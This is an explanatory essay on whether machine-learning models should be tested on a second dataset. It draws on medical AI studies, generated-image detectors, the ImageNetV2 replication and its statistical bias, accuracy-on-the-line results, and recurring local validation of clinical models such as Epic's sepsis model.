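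The best cough model and the simple model had nearly equal AUCs on the Zambian data, 0.76 and 0.75. On other datasets, the cough model's AUC varied widely, from 0.74 on TBscreen recordings of people coughing on request to 0.63 on TBscreen's passively recorded coughs and 0.58 on CODA. The simple model scored 0.65 on TBscreen and 0.66 on CODA, and its scores were much easier to anticipate. Neural networks trained on TBscreen's passive coughs or on CODA scored below 0.6 on other datasets.

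Zhang and colleagues found a shortcut much like the one in the pneumonia study. CODA combines recordings from several countries, which differ in recording devices and in the rate of tuberculosis among participants. The researchers closely replicated the best model from a public competition on CODA. For each country, they calculated the average probability of tuberculosis that the model predicted for participants without the disease. The country's tuberculosis rate explained 95% of the variation in these averages. For every 10-percentage-point rise in the rate, the average prediction rose by 12 percentage points. With a more cautious version of the model, which limited the sound frequencies and balanced the training data by country, the average still rose by about 3 percentage points.

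A model can legitimately make some use of local disease rates, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a cough is more likely to mean tuberculosis where tuberculosis is common. But a model that infers the rate from the recording device will assume too high a rate in places where people use the same device but the disease is rarer. In an earlier test, the competition models' AUCs fell from 0.689–0.743 on CODA to 0.480–0.615 on a Peruvian group recorded under a closely matched protocol.

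In the Zambian data, several devices often recorded the same participant at the same time, so the researchers could also separate the effect of the device from differences between participants. Models trained on one device generally did worse on another, even with the same study population and clinics. Training on three phones together gave an AUC of 0.732 on a separate audio recorder, compared with 0.655, 0.675 and 0.725 for training on each phone alone. The gain over the best single phone is tiny, but nobody would have known in advance which phone was best.

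### Predictions across schizophrenia trials

X-rays and recordings vary with the equipment, so one might expect better transfer from data collected to a common standard. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) examined five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, chosen because they were comparable. All five used the same symptom scale, recorded similar information at the start and measured outcomes at four weeks. The team registered its design in 2016. A regression model used 217 variables to predict which of 1,513 patients would meet the criteria for remission.

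Chekroud and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which chance is 50%. The models averaged 72% on the patients they were trained on, and this is the "high accuracy" in the article's abstract. To test the models on new patients from the same trial, the study used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a tenth of the trial's patients, and this gave 60%. On other trials the models averaged 54%, and the results were significantly above chance for only three of the twenty pairs of trials. Training on four trials and testing on the fifth also gave 54%. A cross-dataset requirement would therefore reveal a drop of six points, from 60% to 54%, rather than the eighteen that the abstract might suggest. This smaller drop still removes more than half of the models' advantage over chance.

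Other teams have had more success. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes models of antipsychotic response trained on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 with a first episode of psychosis. It reports balanced accuracies for remission of 62% to 69% within these groups, and of 64% to 66% when each group's model was tested on the other group. The number of variables may explain part of the difference. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, models with 33 informative variables stayed accurate on new patients after training on only 384 people. Adding many uninformative variables ruined the predictions, even with 1,414 people in the training set. Extra variables often improve a model's fit to its training data, so researchers who rely on that fit have an incentive to add them.

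So some models of antipsychotic response do transfer. But the two sets of models had overlapping same-source scores, with those of Chekroud and colleagues ranging from 56% to 67% across the five trials. A reader who had only the same-source scores would have struggled to tell which models would work on other patients.

### Detectors of generated images

New image generators keep appearing, which is a further problem for programs that detect AI-generated images. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (Duan, 2025) reviews seven papers on such detectors. One method compares how well a generative model can reconstruct real and generated images. Duan cites two later papers in which this method's accuracy fell from 100% to 47% and from 99% to 50% on different datasets. If half the images are real, guessing would score about 50%.

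In *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise*, Qi, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested DIRE, a detector that uses reconstruction error. They trained it on images from each of eleven generators in turn and tested every version on all eleven. The version trained on images from the generator DDIM scored 100% on new DDIM images and 99.5% on images from DDPM, a closely related generator, but 50.5% on images from another generator, ADM. DIRE's accuracy averages about 65% over all 110 pairs of different training and test generators. Their proposed replacement averages about 78%, but it is also close to 50% on some pairs.

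All eleven image sets belong to one benchmark, so this is an out-of-population test within a single collection. Qi and colleagues note that most published work tests detectors within a dataset or across datasets, and rarely on unseen generators. Requiring only a second dataset could still leave detectors untested on unseen generators.

Duan's own experiments help explain how detectors fail. A detector trained with the image-encoding component of one version of Stable Diffusion caught 97.3% of that version's images, but only 16.8% of a later version's and 1.9% of images from a website for sharing AI art. It still recognised at least 92% of real images, so its main fault was classifying generated images as real. In another experiment, Duan compressed the real training images with JPEG and left the generated ones uncompressed. The resulting detector had learned to detect compression, so it correctly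 classified every uncompressed generated image but only 21% of the compressed ones, and it mistook most uncompressed real photographs for generated images.

### Are the published failures a selected sample?

Failures make interesting papers, so a list of published failures is a poor guide to how often models fail. Some of this evidence is open to that objection. Duan cites the falls to 47% and 50% second-hand, and they are striking cases picked from a review of only seven papers. Qi and colleagues chose DIRE as the detector their own method had to beat, so they had no reason to present it favorably.

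Other studies left less room for selective reporting. Rafferty and Rajan, Zhang and colleagues, and Chekroud and colleagues chose their datasets but reported every pairing, including the successful ones. Chekroud and colleagues also chose similar trials, which should have made transfer easier. Zech and colleagues reported all five of their comparisons between a network's own hospitals and outside ones, and found a significant drop in three. Reporting every comparison rules out the suspicion that someone picked the worst result from a large table. These studies still can't establish a failure rate for medical AI in general, because four X-ray collections or five drug trials are not a representative sample of the field.

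Systematic reviews set rules for inclusion and count every study that meets them. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covered 83 studies in which researchers tested an image-based diagnosis algorithm on outside data. More than 80% of the 86 algorithms did worse on the outside data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's news report on the review, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 studies published from 2015 to 2019, found 77 that allowed a direct comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, with individual results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% decline.

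Two further reviews found small differences or none. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* calculated a combined AUC of 0.93 for tests on the developers' own data and 0.90 for tests on outside data. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* looked at detectors of macular degeneration, an eye disease, and found no significant difference in accuracy between nine studies with external validation and five without. But neither comparison tracks how the same models perform on different datasets. If the teams that tested on outside data had built better models, those models could lose accuracy on outside data and still score as well as the others.

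The typical medical model therefore seems to lose only a modest amount of performance outside its home hospital. The case for a requirement can still hold, because it rests on the minority of models that have large losses and are hard to identify beforehand. A reader who knew only that the average loss was 6% would not know whether a particular model would lose nothing or 44%.

The reviews can only measure a drop in performance where researchers chose to test on outside data. Some researchers may have skipped that test because they expected a bad result, which would make the reviewed models look better than the rest. Others may have run it because they already suspected a problem. As long as testing on outside data is voluntary, nobody can tell how much these choices distort the averages. Reporting is also incomplete. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*,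 a review of AI for three-dimensional breast X-rays, covered thirteen studies, of which eight reported results on outside patients and six on patients from the development data. Only one reported both, so readers of the other twelve couldn't calculate a drop.

Leaving the tests to readers would be a poor substitute, because each group interested in a model would have to repeat work that its authors could do once, and some would lack the means. Of the seven papers that Duan reviewed, one came with no code and another with only the training code, so anyone who wanted to test that detector had to train it first. People who tried to reproduce the results of four of the seven got different figures. The authors are better placed than an outsider to find out whether a low score in such cases means that the model transfers badly or that an undocumented step in preparing the images went wrong, which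 an outsider can't easily tell.

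## The case that an ordinary test score is usually enough

Most machine-learning papers claim that a new method beats older ones. If a second dataset lowers every method's score by a similar amount, that claim still holds, and the time and money spent collecting and labelling the dataset haven't changed the conclusion. On this view, large drops matter less than they seem to, because readers mostly use scores to choose between models, and the model that wins on the same-source test usually wins elsewhere too. The evidence for this mostly concerns models that share their training data, whereas the 2011 table compared classifiers trained on different collections. It began with a check on whether years of competition had made two famous test sets unreliable.

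### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger one with 1,000 classes. By 2019 researchers had been competing on both for almost ten years, always with the same test images. A team that tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score is partly fitting its model to the test, a problem called adaptive overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for it by building new test sets to the old recipes. They split the difference between a model's error on the old test set S and the new one S′ into three parts:

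L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′),

where D and D′ are the distributions from which the two sets come. The first part is adaptive overfitting. The second is any unintended difference between the distributions, and the third is chance in the draw of the new images. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about one point either way, so a larger drop must come from the first two parts.

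For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues drew candidate pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and matched the mix of keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labelled the candidates under the original instructions, and the final set had 2,000 images. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the pictures. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the name of a class and selected those that showed it. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. The grids also contained pictures from the original test set, so the team could estimate the spread of selection frequencies in each original class. They then drew ten new pictures per class to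 match that spread. Other researchers call the result ImageNetV2.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The models' ranking changed little, as a selection of the results shows.

| Test set | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
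| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

A straight line describes the relation between old and new scores well. In percentage points, the fits are

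CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 · old − 72.7,
ImageNet: new = 1.11 · old − 20.2.

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test set came with more than a point on the new one. Adaptive overfitting should have produced the opposite pattern, because the later models followed more years of tuning on the old images. Recht and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't cause the drops, which they attribute to slightly harder images in the new test sets. However, they can't exclude overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount.

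To test that explanation, they drew two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates. One used pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the other used the ten most often selected in each class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 3.2 points lower on the first, 2.1 points higher on the second and 11.8 points lower on ImageNetV2. The team had removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three. Changing the selection rule therefore moved scores by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks after AlexNet. On all three sets, a straight line still predicted the new scores from the old ones.

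### A bias in the replication

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to noise in the measured selection frequencies used to match new pictures to the original test set. About ten workers judged each picture, so a measured frequency of 75% could belong to a picture that 65% or 85% of all workers would select. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality filter, so a measured 75% was more likely to be an underestimate for them. The unfiltered Flickr candidates were worse on average, so the same 75% was more likely to be an overestimate. Matching the two by measured frequency therefore put harder pictures into the new set, even though the average measured frequencies were roughly the same.

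Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, the first of coins that always land heads and the second of fair coins. If you flip each coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those coins match the first pile on the recorded flips, but another ten flips would show the difference.

They also work out the size of the effect in a simplified model. If the true selection frequencies of the candidates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), those of the original pictures follow Beta(a + 1, b), and n workers rate each picture, then the new set's true frequencies follow the mixture

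n/(n + a + b) · original + (a + b)/(n + a + b) · candidates.

With a = b = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the mixture is the intended distribution and 29% is the unfiltered one. Forty workers would reduce the unfiltered share to 9%, and no finite number of workers would remove it entirely.

When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. The earlier measurements were 71% and 73%, so ImageNetV2 now looked clearly harder than the original set instead of slightly easier. Changes in how the team recruited workers may explain why both figures rose, but the bias also appears in the earlier team's ratings. Matching with five of those ratings per picture instead of ten increased the accuracy drop from 12 to 14 points.

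Engstrom and colleagues then reweighted the new pictures to match the original selection frequencies. Simple reweighting with the 40 ratings cut the average drop from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also allowed for the remaining noise cut it to 3.6 ± 1.5. They suspect that differences between individual workers, which the model ignores, explain some of the remaining drop. The corrected scores still lie on a line, but its slope is 1.01 ± 0.09 instead of 1.13 ± 0.05. A one-point gain on the old ImageNet test therefore corresponds to a gain of about one point on the new one, and the larger gain seen before the correction may have been partly due to the bias.

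This history supports the case against requiring cross-dataset evaluation. A careful team tried to build an equivalent test set and measured a drop in scores about three times as large as the drop that remained after correction. Researchers required to report a score on a second dataset could easily get a similarly inflated drop, and most readers would attribute it to the model. Comparisons between models held up much better because every model was tested on the same images.

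### Straight lines across thousands of models

Rebuilding a test set by the same procedure is about the mildest possible change of dataset. Two larger studies included bigger changes. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. For each of four separately collected test sets, they fitted a line relating original scores to new scores for the 78 models with ordinary training. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for. It was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet (which shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles), and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames.

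Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models on five datasets. They plotted the scores on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Near the top of the scale, a small gain in points therefore counts for more. With Φ⁻¹ as the probit function, the line is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v,

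and as long as u is positive, models that sit exactly on the line keep their order.

| Training data | Second test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, shrunken ImageNet pictures | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Rendered images of objects, to estimate their pose | The same objects with altered light and texture | 0.975 |
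| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, training longer, adding training images from the same source or changing a network's size moved models along the line but not off it. Logistic regression and other methods that predate deep learning fell on the same line as modern networks. Miller and colleagues point out that where this trend holds, the best model on the old test is also the best choice for the new data. That is close to saying that the ordinary score is enough, but it depends on the trend holding, and they recommend that papers on new training techniques report both scores.

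A second dataset can still reveal models that depart from the line. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as

ρ = new accuracy − the new accuracy that the line predicts from the old one.

Most techniques designed to make models robust had a ρ near zero on the four test sets. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on far more data than ImageNet provides, and even the clearest of these gained only 1.1 to 2.1 points. One network trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the line. The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where a model trained on extra data beat the prediction by 29.1 points. For some models, then, the original test score predicted accuracy less well when the new images differed more from the original ones.

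How the second dataset was built also matters. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that one network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on those pictures, while among the most accurate models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A developer who saw only the ImageNet-A scores would greatly overestimate the differences between good models.

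### Why models keep their order

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines could arise. Every picture has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy there is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Moving to a harder test set changes μ and σ in the same way for every classifier, so on the probit scale the new accuracy is the same linear function of the old accuracy at every skill level.

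The CIFAR-10 results fit this account closely. One model fell 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, and another fell 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%, but both lost 0.45 on the probit scale. The other five models in the 2019 study's summary table lost between 0.42 and 0.47. The better models apparently lost fewer points because they had fewer hard images left to get wrong, not because they were more robust. That would explain most of the slope of 1.69.

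The assumption that does the work is that all models find the same pictures difficult. Miller and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers. Their data form two round clouds in a space of d dimensions, one for each class. The second dataset scales the distance from the clouds' midpoint by a factor α, scales their spread σ by γ, and shifts them by an amount β in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − δ,

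|Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a given classifier relies on, so the shift barely affects any classifier. If β/γσ is 1 and δ is 0.05, the bound allows a deviation of about one percentage point in 10,000 dimensions and about 11 percentage points in 100 dimensions.

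The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier, and shortcuts are a likely reason for this condition to fail. Suppose two hospitals stain tissue differently, and some networks rely on the colour of the stain while others rely on the shape of the cells. Switching hospitals then shifts the data in exactly the direction that the first group uses, so those networks' scores could fall sharply while the others' hardly change.

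### Where the order breaks down

Miller and colleagues found large deviations of this kind in Camelyon17, a medical dataset of tissue patches from several hospitals, which models classify by whether they contain tumour. Among models that were right about 95% of the time on patches from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs can't explain it. Strong data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it. The X-ray networks that Rafferty and Rajan tested also had nearly equal scores on data like their training data but very different scores in Spain.

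The other exceptions are less practical. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 pictures independently, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures themselves. The trend was also less regular on a version of the wildlife data that split training and test images differently. No one has a reliable rule for predicting which pairs of datasets will produce a line, and Miller and colleagues list this as an open question.

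A good fit is also little help in choosing between the best few models, whose scores are close. The ImageNet line covers models from 21% to 83% accuracy, and over so wide a range R² can be near 1 even when models with similar scores change places. PNASNet beat NASNet-A by 0.4 points on the old ImageNet test, but on the new one they tied to the first decimal.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on same-source test data did worse on data from elsewhere. On these datasets, improving the same-source score eventually lowers the other one. The paper also points out that researchers who keep only the models with the best same-source scores will miss the best performers elsewhere. This somewhat weakens the evidence for a linear relationship between the two scores,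 since a collection of models built and tuned for high same-source accuracy may contain few that would show a reversal.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find that a reversal can occur when noisy data, such as wrong labels, is combined with nuisance features, which are details irrelevant to the task. For example, a model can fit a mislabelled picture only by relying on its irrelevant details, which may not hurt accuracy on similar pictures but may greatly reduce it where those details change. For linear classifiers, the researchers prove a minimum for the error on outside data, given the amounts of noise and nuisance. They add that shortcuts can have the same effect by obscuring the more complex features that matter. Wrong labels and shortcuts are both common in medical data, so the same-source score would be a risky basis for choosing a medical model.

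### Predicting outside accuracy without labels

Labels are usually the expensive part of a second dataset. If developers could predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled pictures, they could check it on new data without paying for labels. Some methods use the model's confidence. Average thresholded confidence, for instance, sets a threshold on labelled data from the original dataset so that the share of answers above it matches the model's accuracy. The share of answers above that threshold on the new pictures is then the predicted accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead uses how often pairs of models give the same answer, because agreement on the original and new datasets tends to follow a line similar to the one for accuracy.

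*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets. It scored each method by how well its predictions ranked the models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a complete reversal. It counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The table shows three of the methods. The last, dispersion, measures how far apart the classes lie in a model's internal representation.

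| Test dataset | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Dispersion | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.75 | 2 |
| CelebA (faces), worst subgroup | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0 |
| CheXpert (X-rays), worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | 0.78 | 1 |

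Agreement ranks models almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 and tends to rank them backwards on Camelyon17 and CheXpert. Dispersion is the only effective method on CheXpert but does poorly on ImageNetV2. A developer without labels from the new source has no obvious way to know which method to trust.

The worst results come from datasets in which a shortcut fails for one subgroup. Most of the blond people in CelebA's training pictures are women, and models learn to use gender as a cue for hair color. Yu and colleagues explain that the models then classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so methods that rely on confidence count these errors as correct. When Yu and colleagues divided another dataset by the kind of object shown, where no shortcut was involved, prediction worked about as well for each part as for the whole. The methods therefore tend to fail in the situation that supporters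 of a cross-dataset requirement worry about.

Trends in average accuracy can also miss such subgroups. A group that makes up 1% of a test set can change the average by at most one point, so a model could fail on the entire group and stay close to the line. Still, the satellite models followed a line with an R² of 0.984 even though the outside score was their accuracy in the worst region. Miller and colleagues could show this only because they had labelled images from every region.

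Same-source scores can also mislead developers who are choosing training data. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two artificial sets of symbol sequences. The first had highly regular background patterns but seldom contained the clue needed for a later task, and the second had simpler backgrounds and nearly always contained it. Small language models predicted held-out sequences better on the first set in all three training runs, but in two of the three, the model trained on the second set did better at the task once the backgrounds changed. Li designed the data to produce this reversal, so the result shows only that such a reversal can occur.

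### Ranking and certifying

A test can rank systems perfectly without showing how accurate they will be on other data, which many readers also want to know. Suppose that two pedestrian detectors are right on 90% and 80% of the photographs in their same-source test, and on 78% and 65% in a second dataset. The order is the same in both, giving a Spearman correlation of 1, and a buyer who chose the first detector on its same-source score alone chose correctly. But if a safety rule requires 85% accuracy, the first detector appears to meet it by five points on the same-source test, while both detectors fail on the second dataset.

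Most of the evidence for relying on the ordinary test score concerns ranking models against each other, rather than certifying that a model is good enough. ImageNetV2 is the best case for relying on that score, yet every model lost at least ten points on it before correction.

If the line relating accuracy on two datasets is known, a model's score on the first can sometimes be used to predict its score on the second. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for pairs such as CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set, the line predicts the new accuracy of models with ordinary training to within one percentage point. Once a few teams had tested models on the second dataset, later teams could estimate their own results from the line, which would avoid most of the work of a blanket requirement. Someone would still have to collect and label the second dataset first. The estimates would also depend on new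 models behaving like those already tested, which the Camelyon17 results show isn't guaranteed.

The choice of pictures for the second test also strongly affects a model's score, but it barely affects how models rank. If an ImageNet model scores 80% on the original test and its score changes by the average amount on each of the three new versions, it would score about 68% on ImageNetV2, 77% on the pictures that at least 70% of workers selected, and 82% on the most often selected ones. With a pass mark of 75%, it would fail on ImageNetV2 and pass on the other two.

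Certification also needs larger samples. A detector that is right on 86% of 1,000 new photographs has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so its true accuracy could easily be below 85%. When two detectors are tested on the same photographs, an unusually hard batch tends to lower both scores, so the difference between them is often more precise than either score alone. Researchers who claim only to beat an earlier method, on a kind of data where models have kept the same ranking before, can reasonably rely on the same-source test. A developer who claims that a detector meets the 85% limit needs labelled photographs like those it will be used on, and enough of them that the whole margin of error is above 85%.

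## The case for testing where the system will be used

The place that plans to use an AI system is usually the best source of test cases like those the system will handle. Several medical researchers therefore argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients and keep checking it for as long as staff rely on it. They think a test on one outside dataset can mislead, because a model may pass it and then fail at another hospital, or fail it and still be useful at its own hospital.

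### Models that depend on local practice

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) give a hypothetical example in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care*. Hospital A builds a model that flags patients at high risk of catching a contagious infection on the ward, and a study on new patients there finds that it helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the model and gets poor results, because hospital A has a policy on antibiotic use and hospital B does not. The policy changes how likely a patient with a given record is to become infected, so a model trained on hospital A's records can predict poorly at hospital B even though it is still useful at hospital A.

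A lower score elsewhere may also reflect the patients rather than the model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 104 heart disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 on the development data to 0.64 on outside data. The outside data came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit similar patients, who are harder to rank by risk. Adjusting for this raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the mix of patients rather than from the models getting worse.

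Futoma and colleagues also believe that requiring one model to suit every hospital produces mediocre models. In their view, journals want results that interest many readers and vendors want a product they can sell everywhere, so developers sacrifice accuracy at individual sites to make a model that works at more of them. The article includes no measurements of this trade-off. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* provides some support, reporting that simple intensive-care models trained only on local data often beat complex models trained elsewhere.

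How widely this argument applies depends on the model's inputs. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) single out "operational inputs", which describe how a hospital delivers care rather than the patient's body. They would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because care differs so much between those cities. One of them, Nigam Shah, accepts in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that models based only on biology should work the same way for everyone.

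It can be hard to tell which kind of model one has. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Much of the network's accuracy came from these other differences, which it picked up from the X-rays, rather than from the fractures themselves.

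Such a network could pass a test at its own hospital and still give doctors little new information. Futoma and colleagues raise a similar worry about models that predict death in intensive care. Many of those deaths follow a decision to stop treatment, so the model is largely predicting what the doctors will decide. Futoma and colleagues want developers to find out why a model is right as well as how often.

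### Validated for whom?

In *Targeted validation* (2022), Sperrin, Riley and colleagues ask researchers to name the patients and setting a model is meant for and then test it on data that match. Their example is T-MACS, a model that estimates the probability of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. Its developers used data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city. This is good evidence of how it performs in Manchester, but a London hospital would need a new test. Another study of the model, in Australia and New Zealand, offers little evidence for Manchester or London, although it would be valuable to a hospital in Sydney. Sperrin and colleagues therefore object to calling any model "validated" without saying for which patients and settings.

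Sperrin and colleagues consider an outside test unnecessary if a hospital builds a model for its own use from a large, representative sample of its patients and tests it thoroughly on data from the same source. The hospital must correct for overfitting and should check the results across different periods and groups of patients. When no suitable data exist for the intended setting, they recommend describing the mismatch between the available data and that setting, which they call a validation gap, and reweighting the available results to resemble the target population where possible.

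Van Calster and colleagues put more weight on external tests. They argue that no model is ever validated once and for all, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They recommend testing promising models at many sites, then running a local study before each hospital starts using one and monitoring it afterwards. But they question journals that require "an external validation" of every new model, partly because authors can meet the requirement by reporting one favourable result.

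Futoma and colleagues agree that only data from several centres can show whether a model transfers to a new institution, but they don't think a hospital needs to know that before using its own model. Sperrin and colleagues object to datasets that researchers choose because they are easy to get, not to outside tests in general. Three of these four researchers also co-wrote *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024), which describes external validation studies as important and often neglected.

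### Recurring local validation

Youssef and colleagues go further and would replace external validation as the standard test. They borrow their alternative, recurring local validation, from the way technology companies maintain models after release. A hospital would proceed in four steps:

1. It runs the model on records of its past patients and compares the predictions with what happened to them.
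2. It runs the model in "silent mode" on current patients, recording the predictions and checking them against the outcomes before anyone uses them in treatment. A hospital without suitable past records can start here.
3. It uses the data from the silent phase to fine-tune the model for its own patients.
4. It puts the model into use, repeats the checks at intervals and updates the model to maintain its performance.

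A shorter version in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023), adds that staff in different hospitals act differently on the same recommendation, so only a test on site can measure the effects on costs, workload and fairness. Neither version specifies how often to repeat the checks, how many cases they need or what score is good enough.

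There is a strong case for repeating local tests. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so it was overestimating the risk by a factor of 2.7 instead of 1.4. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

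Checks also become harder to interpret once staff act on the predictions. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents the illness, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. A false alarm can also look correct, because researchers often define sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the alert may prompt those orders. Results from the silent phase avoid both problems.

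### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*. (Youssef and colleagues give the lower figure as 0.73.)

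*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who developed sepsis, or 67%. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it flagged had not already received timely antibiotics.

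Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore reflects both different patients and a different definition of sepsis.

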